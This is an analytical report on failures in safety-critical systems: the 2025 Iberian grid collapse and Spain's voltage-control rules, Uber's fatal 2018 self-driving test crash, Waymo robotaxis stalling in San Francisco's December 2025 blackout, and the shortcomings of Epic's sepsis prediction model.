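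Automatic defences then disconnected pumps and customers. They worked as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. Disconnecting customers does not lower a high voltage, and it can raise the voltage further by reducing the load on the lines. The defence plan therefore also had a specification failure.

The panel's simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power would have prevented the cascade. In the simulations, Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with the rest of Europe when the grid had more inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in speed, though some commentators blamed a lack of it. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) also rejects the claims that low inertia or too much renewable energy caused the collapse.

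### Which plants had a duty to control voltage

A Spanish technical rule, Operating Procedure 7.4, required conventional plants to control voltage. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) lists these as gas, coal, nuclear and large hydroelectric plants. A 2014 royal decree covered wind and solar plants, which ran at a fixed power factor. Renewables, including hydroelectric plants, were generating 82% of Spain's electricity at 12:30, so most of the generation on the grid was probably not required to respond to voltage.

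Many wind and solar plants could have helped control the voltage. According to slides by EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but did not use that capability. Renewable energy associations, in a statement reprinted by Strategic Energy, said the law did not let their members take part in voltage control. Both can be true if one rule covers how a plant is built and another covers how it runs. Either way, the plants at a fixed power factor were following the rules while they made the voltage problem worse. This was a specification failure, and it was unusually cheap to fix at any plant that already had the equipment.

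Procedure 7.4 required conventional plants to help control voltage by matching their reactive power to a reference value at least 75% of the time. The panel found that several large generators did not do this, though ENTSO-E adds that some may have had exemptions. For any plant without an exemption, this was a reliability failure.

Procedure 7.4 was itself too weak. It didn't specify how quickly a plant had to react, and it set no penalty for missing the target. If compliance is measured over an hour, a plant can miss its reference value for 15 minutes and still meet the 75% target. The voltage brought down the grid in about a minute and a half, so a plant could have met the target and contributed nothing during that time.

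According to pv magazine's report on the panel's findings, Red Eléctrica's operators had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power they needed and the amount plants were delivering. They could not see the shortfall until the voltage rose, and by then it was too late to start another plant.

Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, partly disagrees about the rules. In its *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), it maintains that the electricity system had regulatory tools and mechanisms to guarantee supply at the time of the blackout. That would shift blame from the specification towards the companies that had to apply it. The CNMC is hardly neutral, because it approves operating procedures, including 7.4. Its claim may be fair for conventional plants, whose duty to control voltage was clear enough for the panel to find breaches,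 but it doesn't apply to wind and solar plants, which had no such duty.

### Plants that disconnected to protect themselves

As a fallback, protective equipment disconnects a power plant when the voltage stays above a threshold for longer than a set time. This is an easy choice for the owner, because a few hours of lost sales cost far less than a ruined transformer. But a plant that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises for every plant nearby.

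Suppose each disconnection raises the voltage enough to disconnect *R* more plants on average. If *R* is below 1, the cascade stops after a total of about 1/(1 − *R*) disconnections, or two when *R* is one half. If *R* is above 1, the cascade usually grows until few plants are still connected. *R* depends on how close the plants are to their disconnection thresholds, so the same fault can be harmless one day and bring down the grid on another.

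Spain allowed its grid to operate very close to the voltage at which plants could disconnect. The 400 kV grid could operate at up to 435 kV on occasion, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. At the rate the voltage rose at Olmedilla, it would cross a 5 kV margin in 19 seconds. Portugal's operating limit is 420 kV, and the voltage in Spain was below that when its final climb began, so Spain's higher limit did not use up the margin by itself. The higher limit probably mattered more because it gave operators less reason to treat 425 kV as an emergency.

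The panel found that some plants were set to disconnect at voltages they were required to withstand, and that some equipment disconnected at once instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Settings that broke the rules were reliability failures. The Granada case is less clear. The excess voltage that triggered the disconnection was on the generators' side of the transformer, and Red Eléctrica says the transmission grid was still below 435 kV even after the transformer had disconnected. The panel also noted that some local networks that collect power from several plants controlled their voltage in ways that did not suit the wider grid.

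At 12:33:18, the voltage at one plant reached 443.8 kV, more than the rules required it to withstand. The government committee treats disconnections from about this point on as expected. So the plants that disconnected first may have broken the rules, but the rules allowed most of the later disconnections, which completed the grid's collapse.

The European system for classifying grid incidents has a similar gap, because it counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. According to the section of the panel's report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. The classification therefore records the blackout but not the overvoltage that caused it.

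### Who blames whom

In June 2025, Red Eléctrica (2025) said that some plants had disconnected wrongly and others had breached Procedure 7.4. It had planned the day assuming that every plant would meet its obligations. It added that its reactors had worked correctly but could not make up for plants that failed to respond to the voltage.

The large power companies blame Red Eléctrica. Marina Serrano, president of their association Aelec, said that Red Eléctrica had run the grid that day with less synchronous generation (the large rotating machines found mostly in conventional plants) than on any other day of the year. She also said it had ignored repeated warnings of voltage control problems (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026). Companies also told the government committee about earlier episodes of unstable voltage, two of them in the week before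 the blackout.

The government blamed more than one party. Its committee found that the grid lacked sufficient voltage control, and energy minister Sara Aagesen said earlier action could have prevented the collapse (Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025)).

These accounts are largely compatible, since Red Eléctrica may have scheduled too few plants and those plants may also have provided too little voltage control. Red Eléctrica's assumption that everyone would comply is a weak defence, because a planner who knows that plants face no penalty for failing to comply has good reason to schedule a spare plant. Serrano's argument is also incomplete, because the number of plants running doesn't show whether each controlled voltage as required.

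The panel accepted parts of both accounts. It found that some generators did not control voltage adequately, and that Red Eléctrica switched its reactors by hand, so that only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32 and the rest could not be connected in time. It did not rank these causes or assign liability. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel's members came from grid operators and regulators, including Red Eléctrica and the CNMC, and experts from Austria and Hungary led it. The generating companies were not represented. However, Modern Power Systems reports that the panel had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish generators and local network companies, and that some data was still missing when the panel wrote its first report in 2025.

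In April 2026 the CNMC began opening proceedings over suspected infringements, which it stressed did not by themselves cause the blackout (Libertad Digital's *Lluvia de expedientes de la CNMC por el apagón* (2026)). The most serious charge against Red Eléctrica concerns its scheduling of plants and could bring a fine of up to €60 million, according to Renascença's *Espanha. Supervisor responsabiliza Red Eléctrica por falha grave no apagão* (2026). Two other cases are in the same category, one against the company that runs the Almaraz and Trillo nuclear plants and one against Iberdrola's nuclear business.

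By December 2026, the CNMC had worked out its first proposed fines, but only for minor infringements, for which the maximum fine is €600,000 (Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026)). It expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's case until last (Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026)).

### Deaths and lost services

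At least seven people in Spain and one in Portugal may have died because of the power cut, from causes such as candle fires and generator fumes. The connection is plausible, since people light candles and start generators when the power fails, but it depends on the circumstances of each death. A generator, for example, usually kills only if someone runs it in an enclosed space. The count can also miss people who were already ill, because their deaths may look natural even if a breathing machine stopped or an ambulance came late. ENTSO-E's briefing gives no death toll.

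Linking a death to a particular plant's failure to act is even harder. The panel's simulations support the claim that absorbing more reactive power would have prevented the blackout, but no single plant could have provided all of the extra absorption.

The loss of services is much better documented. Trains stopped, traffic signals went dark, and telephone and internet services failed across much of the peninsula. Some parts of Portugal had no power for up to 12 hours, and some parts of Spain for up to 16. Attempts to restart the grid from local plants failed in several Spanish regions, so engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring ones. Local network companies and generators also lost some of the telephone service they needed to restore power.

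### How the rules have changed

Spain revised Procedure 7.4 on 12 June 2025. According to laSexta's *Un año del apagón*, the new version took effect in early 2026 and allows renewable plants to control voltage dynamically once they have been approved for it. This removes the legal obstacle that the renewable associations complained of. But as laSexta describes it, the new version doesn't require plants to do this, and a wind or solar plant whose owner doesn't seek approval can presumably stay at a fixed power factor.

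Allowing plants to control voltage may be enough if their owners have a reason to do it, such as payment for each megavar they absorb. In 2025, Red Eléctrica went further and asked for a voltage control service that would cover all generation. The panel recommended that generators stop using fixed power factors wherever possible, that grid operators switch reactors automatically, and that Spain keep its grid between 380 and 420 kV. All its recommendations are voluntary, but it also urged regulators to check compliance and use penalties and incentives.

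Since the day after the blackout, Red Eléctrica has run more gas plants than before to make up for the missing voltage control. This had cost €666 million by the end of March 2026, or about €60 million a month, which is about as much as the largest fine Red Eléctrica could face.

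## Driverless cars that did not brake, and driverless cars that stopped

A driverless car's usual fallback is to stop, but stopping can also be a harmful failure to act. In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, failed to brake for a woman crossing the road and killed her. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped so often instead of driving on that they held up fire crews and an ambulance.

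### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with radar, cameras, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) and software that drove the car along pre-mapped routes. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Just before 10 pm on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The table condenses the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstruction of what the software recorded, published in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

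| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software classified her as | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and travelling along the next lane by turns |
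| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer around her; the software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The hold ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
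| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed a little in the last seconds only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions. For example, if the lidar detects an object 3 metres from the kerb and, a second later, 4.4 metres from it, the software can calculate that the object is crossing the road at walking pace. If it reclassifies the object and drops the first position, it can no longer calculate a speed. In Tempe, the software treated the woman as standing still after reclassifying her, and by the time it had collected new positions it was about to reclassify her again.

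Uber had also not designed its software to treat crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. The software could still have predicted such a crossing from a pedestrian's speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Uber's failure to design for these crossings is hard to excuse, because its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators routinely met people crossing mid-block and had covered this in training.

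### Why the software held back the brakes

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 70% of the car's maximum, or changing the braking force more abruptly than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator at the start of that second.

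Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no visible reason is easy to hit from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB did not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

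After that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. It therefore braked least in the worst emergencies, when hard braking could no longer prevent a crash but could have made it less deadly.

A rough calculation shows how much the delay mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. If it had braked at once at 7 m/s², its speed on reaching that point would have been

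$$\sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 8 \text{ m/s}$$

or 18 mph. But under the limit of 5 m/s³ the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to full force, and the car had only 1.2. Without the delay but with that limit, it would have hit her at about 35 mph, hardly slower than the actual 39. With the looser limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been about 24 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. All of these figures assume that she was still in the car's path when it reached her.

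The four seconds before the emergency mattered more than the one-second delay. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres even within Uber's limits.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the simulations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got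 similar results on a closed track with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

### The person behind the wheel

The operator was looking down when the software first detected the woman, and looked up about a second before the impact. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such use. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone.

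The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The operator could have prevented the crash, since the pedestrian was in plain view the whole time. But Uber had made her the main safeguard for situations its software could not handle, and then made that safeguard weaker. In the autumn of 2017, it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It had a camera pointing at every operator but rarely checked the recordings. The alarm in Tempe sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

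The NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the loss of attention in people who supervise a machine that nearly always works. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Her distraction explains the crash fairly well, but Uber would have faced much the same risk with another lone operator.

The software's part in the crash was a specification failure. The system reported no faults in its sensors or programs, and it was working as Uber had designed it to when it reclassified the pedestrian, discarded her earlier tracking history and delayed braking.

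### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. It resumed nine months later, with two people in each car again, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Its engineers had removed the one-second delay, made the software brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and let it keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying the object. The software could now also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. The engineers had also changed the frequency of Uber's radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, which suggests that Uber could have fixed the incompatibility earlier if it had made the effort.

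Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with the new software, which braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the woman. The company reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph. A car at 45 mph needs about three times the distance to stop, so its software has to decide whether to brake while objects are further away and harder to identify.

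### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Smart Cities Dive reported that the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later.

In California, drivers treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns crossing. Waymo designed its cars to do the same, but a car would sometimes send a *confirmation check* to a remote assistant, a person who reviews the situation and responds. The car stood still until the response came. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent requests faster than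 the assistants could answer them.

Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors in March 2026 that the cars had coped with the early stages of the blackout. As it continued into the evening, the cars sent more requests to remote assistants, and answers took longer. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines (The Voice of San Francisco), for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

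Waymo at first would not disclose how many cars had stopped, and its representative cited "trade secret" concerns at a January conference with state regulators (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). The company later reported 1,593 stoppages, each of at least two minutes. Some accounts, including KQED's, report this as more than 1,500 stopped cars, but a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so many must have stopped more than once. The number of cars that stopped is still unpublished. The stoppages add up to at least 53 hours. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

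### Whom the stopped cars blocked

At least three of the cars directly hindered emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The authority did not report whether the patient came to harm. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Stopped cars also held up city buses.

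The city could not easily get the cars moved. Its emergency dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. At 5:46 pm the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted one of Waymo's chief executives that a car was blocking a fire engine from reaching an active fire, according to a San Francisco Chronicle article reprinted by Mass Transit (2026). Waymo suspended its service at about six, nearly five hours after the power cut began, and had its cars pull over or return to their depots. At 8:24 pm the mayor was still asking whether the cars were off the roads, so apparently nobody had told him promptly.

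Waymo told the supervisors that it had carried on so long because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic. At least 63 of the stoppages, or about 4%, ended only when someone came to retrieve the car. Waymo's crews handled nearly all of these retrievals, and first responders moved at least two cars.

### The minimal risk condition

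In driving standards, a *minimal risk condition* is a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, that a driverless car reaches when a failure of its driving system prevents it from continuing. Arizona's governor used roughly this definition, which follows federal guidance, in an executive order signed on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the Tempe crash. The order required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare that the cars could reach such a condition. Uber made no declaration because it had a person in the car.

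A declaration would not have saved the woman in Tempe, because a minimal risk condition, by this definition, follows a failure of the driving system, and Uber's software had registered no failure. The only sign of trouble was that the software kept changing its classification of something ahead. A rule that made a car slow down whenever its software could not consistently classify an object ahead would have covered the case, but it would also have caused more false alarms over bushes and plastic bags.

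The San Francisco cars fit the definition no better, because they could still drive and were only waiting for an answer. Yet the definition gives a complete stop as its example of a reasonably safe state, so a company could argue that a car stopped in the middle of a junction had reached one. Fortune (2025) described cars that stopped there, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

The definition also covers only one car at a time and does not specify who the state must be safe for. A stop in a traffic lane may be safe enough for the passenger but dangerous for a patient in an ambulance behind it. Parking at the kerb, as Waymo eventually told its cars to do, is better for both. That requires a free space and a car that can still drive, so a car with failed sensors may have to stop where it is. The cars in San Francisco could still drive, and a more careful standard would have required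 them to leave the lane before stopping.

### One stopped car and hundreds

A single car that waits two minutes for an answer does little harm, because other drivers go around it and an assistant is usually free. This changes when many cars ask at once. Suppose that *N* cars are driving in a blackout, that each drives for *D* minutes before it needs an answer, and that the assistants can answer *m* requests a minute between them. Once the assistants are overloaded, they work without a break, so each car gets an answer once every *N*/*m* minutes. It spends *D* of those minutes driving and the rest waiting:

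$$W = \frac{N}{m} - D$$

The table shows the result with ten assistants who each need a minute per request, and with cars that each drive for ten minutes between requests. These numbers are invented, since Waymo has not published its own.

| Cars in the blackout | Average wait | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 minute | 5 |
| 200 | 10 minutes | 100 |
| 400 | 30 minutes | 300 |
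| 800 | 70 minutes | 700 |

With 50 cars, the assistants are idle half the time. Above about 110 cars, each car added to the fleet increases the number standing still by one. A company that tested its procedure with a small fleet would not see this problem, which may be why Waymo's checks worked in earlier and smaller outages. The real situation was probably worse than the formula implies, because stopped cars cause traffic jams, which delay the crews who come to move them. Waymo also told the supervisors that the surge in requests had slowed its answers on the hotline for first responders, who could have reported the blocked roads.

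Reassuring figures for one car mislead because many cars can fail from the same cause. If each of 800 cars stood still for one minute in a thousand, independently of the others, on average fewer than one would be stopped at any time. A blackout stops them all in the same hours, when more ambulances and fire engines need clear roads to respond to fires, accidents and failed medical equipment. Spain's power plants had the same weakness when they disconnected to protect themselves. In the imagined city, the controller's traffic signals, driverless cars and emergency dispatch might all go into their fallback states within a minute of one another.

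Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the government should require companies to have backup remote assistants for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026)). In the example with 400 cars, about four times as many assistants would remove the queue, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Cutting the cars' requests for help to a quarter would work about as well, and Waymo mainly took this approach. It sent its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also said it had improved its staffing for large incidents, but would not give numbers.

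Neither measure settles what a car should do when it gets no answer. Remote assistance depends on a mobile network, and much of the telephone service failed during the Iberian blackout. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in the same Reuters article that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. A time limit would help. For example, after 30 seconds without a reply, a car could take its turn as at any four-way stop, or pull over if it could not proceed safely.

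### Does stopping prevent more harm than it causes?

Developers reply that a cautious car prevents far more harm than it causes. KQED reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. If the company's figure is even roughly right, the injuries avoided could outweigh a few hours of blocked junctions a year. A car that fails to stop can kill someone, as happened in Tempe.

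But the 88% compares Waymo's cars with human drivers, so it doesn't show whether the confirmation checks save lives. To find that out, Waymo would have to compare its cars with and without the checks. The figure also leaves out harm from delay. If a patient dies because an ambulance arrives 40 minutes late, the death isn't counted, because no car has crashed. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation, which found that the cars bring fewer of the risks that come with human drivers but more disruption of emergency services.

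The cars' 7,000 crossings at dark signals, all without incident according to Waymo, are more relevant, but they don't rule out a high crash rate. When something has not happened in *n* attempts, statisticians commonly put the highest plausible rate at 3/*n*, which here is about one in 2,300. A crash at one in every 2,300 dark signals would be a terrible record for a fleet that can cross several thousand in a day. Some of the crossings presumably followed a remote check, so they are weak evidence of how the cars would do without one.

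William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance, telling the Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams if the company had let them drive without the extra check. He may be right, and Waymo's later update suggests that its engineers partly agreed. But he is arguing for stopping less, which counts against the claim that stopping was the safe choice that evening.

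### Inquiries and new rules in 2026

San Francisco cannot regulate driverless taxis, which in California fall under the state's Public Utilities Commission and Department of Motor Vehicles. In January, the commission asked companies and city agencies how the stoppages had affected first responders. At the supervisors' hearing on 2 March, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, admitted that "we did not perform well" (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). The day before the hearing, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting.

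A 2024 state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to start connecting first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds. The 53-minute wait in December was about a hundred times as long. The law also covers electronic requests to keep cars out of an emergency area. The law gives firefighters a faster way to report a blocked road, but the company still needs someone free to move the car.

Three days after that date, Waymo cars were again part of a traffic jam, during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. Lurie asked the state to set standards for how driverless cars behave in emergencies and at major events (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)).

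In November 2026, the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026)). This time the cars had driven through construction zones, as CBS News reported, when they should have stopped. Nothing published so far connects those incidents with the update that made the cars more decisive at dark traffic lights.

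## A hospital warning tool that missed most sepsis patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three people who die in American hospitals have it. Antibiotics and fluids work best early, but the first signs, such as a racing heart and shortness of breath, also occur in many other illnesses. Hundreds of US hospitals therefore adopted a warning tool from Epic Systems, the company whose medical records software more than half of them used. In 2021, researchers reported that the tool had failed to flag two-thirds of the sepsis patients at one large medical centre.

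*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. If this increase is relative, and 10% of promptly treated patients die, a six-hour delay raises mortality to about 12.7%, or one extra death for every 38 patients. Other differences between patients treated early and those treated late may partly explain the link.

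### How the model scores patients

The Epic Sepsis Model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using the vital signs, laboratory results and other data in a patient's record. The first version, released in 2018, multiplied each item by a fixed weight, added the results and converted the total into a probability. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the model, explained in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is meant to be the percentage chance of sepsis within the next six hours. The software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. Singh's hospital set it at 6.

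An alert doesn't start treatment, and staff can recognise sepsis without one, so the model is a care system only to the extent that staff rely on it to detect sepsis.

### What the Michigan researchers found

Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published their test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), they reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis using criteria similar to those of Medicare and the CDC, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

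Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of these (67%), although it flagged 18% of all stays. The table shows the results per 1,000 stays.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 776 | 934 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case. If staff had reassessed a patient every time the score passed 6, they would have needed 109 assessments to find one case of sepsis occurring in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

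The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The first version did worse still in two county emergency departments in Texas. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues found that it caught 14.7% of cases there, with a median warning time of zero minutes (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024).

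### A model that learned from doctors' suspicions

Epic had trained the model on stays that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh pointed out that Epic had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The model also took antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treating an infection.

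A later Michigan study found that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). Dutta and colleagues report that the model's AUC was 0.62 at first and fell to 0.47 when the researchers kept only the predictions from before treatment.

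The 2021 results contain a similar pattern. Of the patients whom the model flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics by three hours after sepsis began. Of those it missed, 40%, or about 684, had not received them by then either. The model therefore flagged about 21% of the patients whom staff treated late, but 39% of those whom they treated in time. It helped least with the patients who most needed a second pair of eyes. Part of the gap could have a more favourable explanation, since an alert that led to prompt treatment would move a patient into the second group. (MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find* (2021) says that the model caught only 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed, but the 183 are 7% of all sepsis patients.)

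This was mainly a specification failure. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. The model predicted the outcome Epic had chosen, but a nurse needs to know which patients have sepsis that nobody suspects yet.

### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic objected that the Michigan team had used a low threshold and had not done the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms. But a higher threshold can only increase the number of missed patients. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and the Michigan hospital used it in practice.

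The company had a better argument when it said the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. They represent about five patients per 1,000 stays. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each of them, and then act on the alert.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that fixed several of these problems. Epic trained it using a clinical definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, instead of bills, and hospitals could retrain it on their own patients. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

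Three evaluations appeared in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems that had begun using the new version, with the threshold set at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits and stays in Massachusetts without showing staff the scores. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston to test the version without local training.

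| Evaluation | Version | Threshold | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | First | 6 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | Second | 14 to 37, by site | 60%, by design | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second | 9 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second | 25 | 62% | 14.5% |

The rows differ in their patients and their definitions of sepsis, so only Wong and colleagues' direct comparison of the two versions is fair. With both versions set to catch 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version had sepsis, about half the share for the second. Dutta and colleagues found that the second version mostly kept its accuracy before treatment began, though its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they included only predictions from before the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors order when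 they suspect sepsis.

The new version still leaves out some patients because its scores are unreliable during the first hour unless a blood count is available, and Epic recommends ignoring those scores. Wong and colleagues excluded the 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients who met the criteria within that hour without a blood count. If the model catches 60% of the rest, it catches about 42% of all sepsis patients there.

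In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version of the tool, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second.

### When an alert is worth sending

No threshold can remove both missed detections and false alarms, but a hospital can choose the one that costs least. Suppose that a patient has a probability *p* of developing sepsis, that a false alarm costs *F*, and that staying silent about a real case costs *M*. An alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, because it is wasted if the patient has no sepsis. Silence has an expected cost of *pM*. The alert is the better choice when

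$$(1-p)F < pM, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

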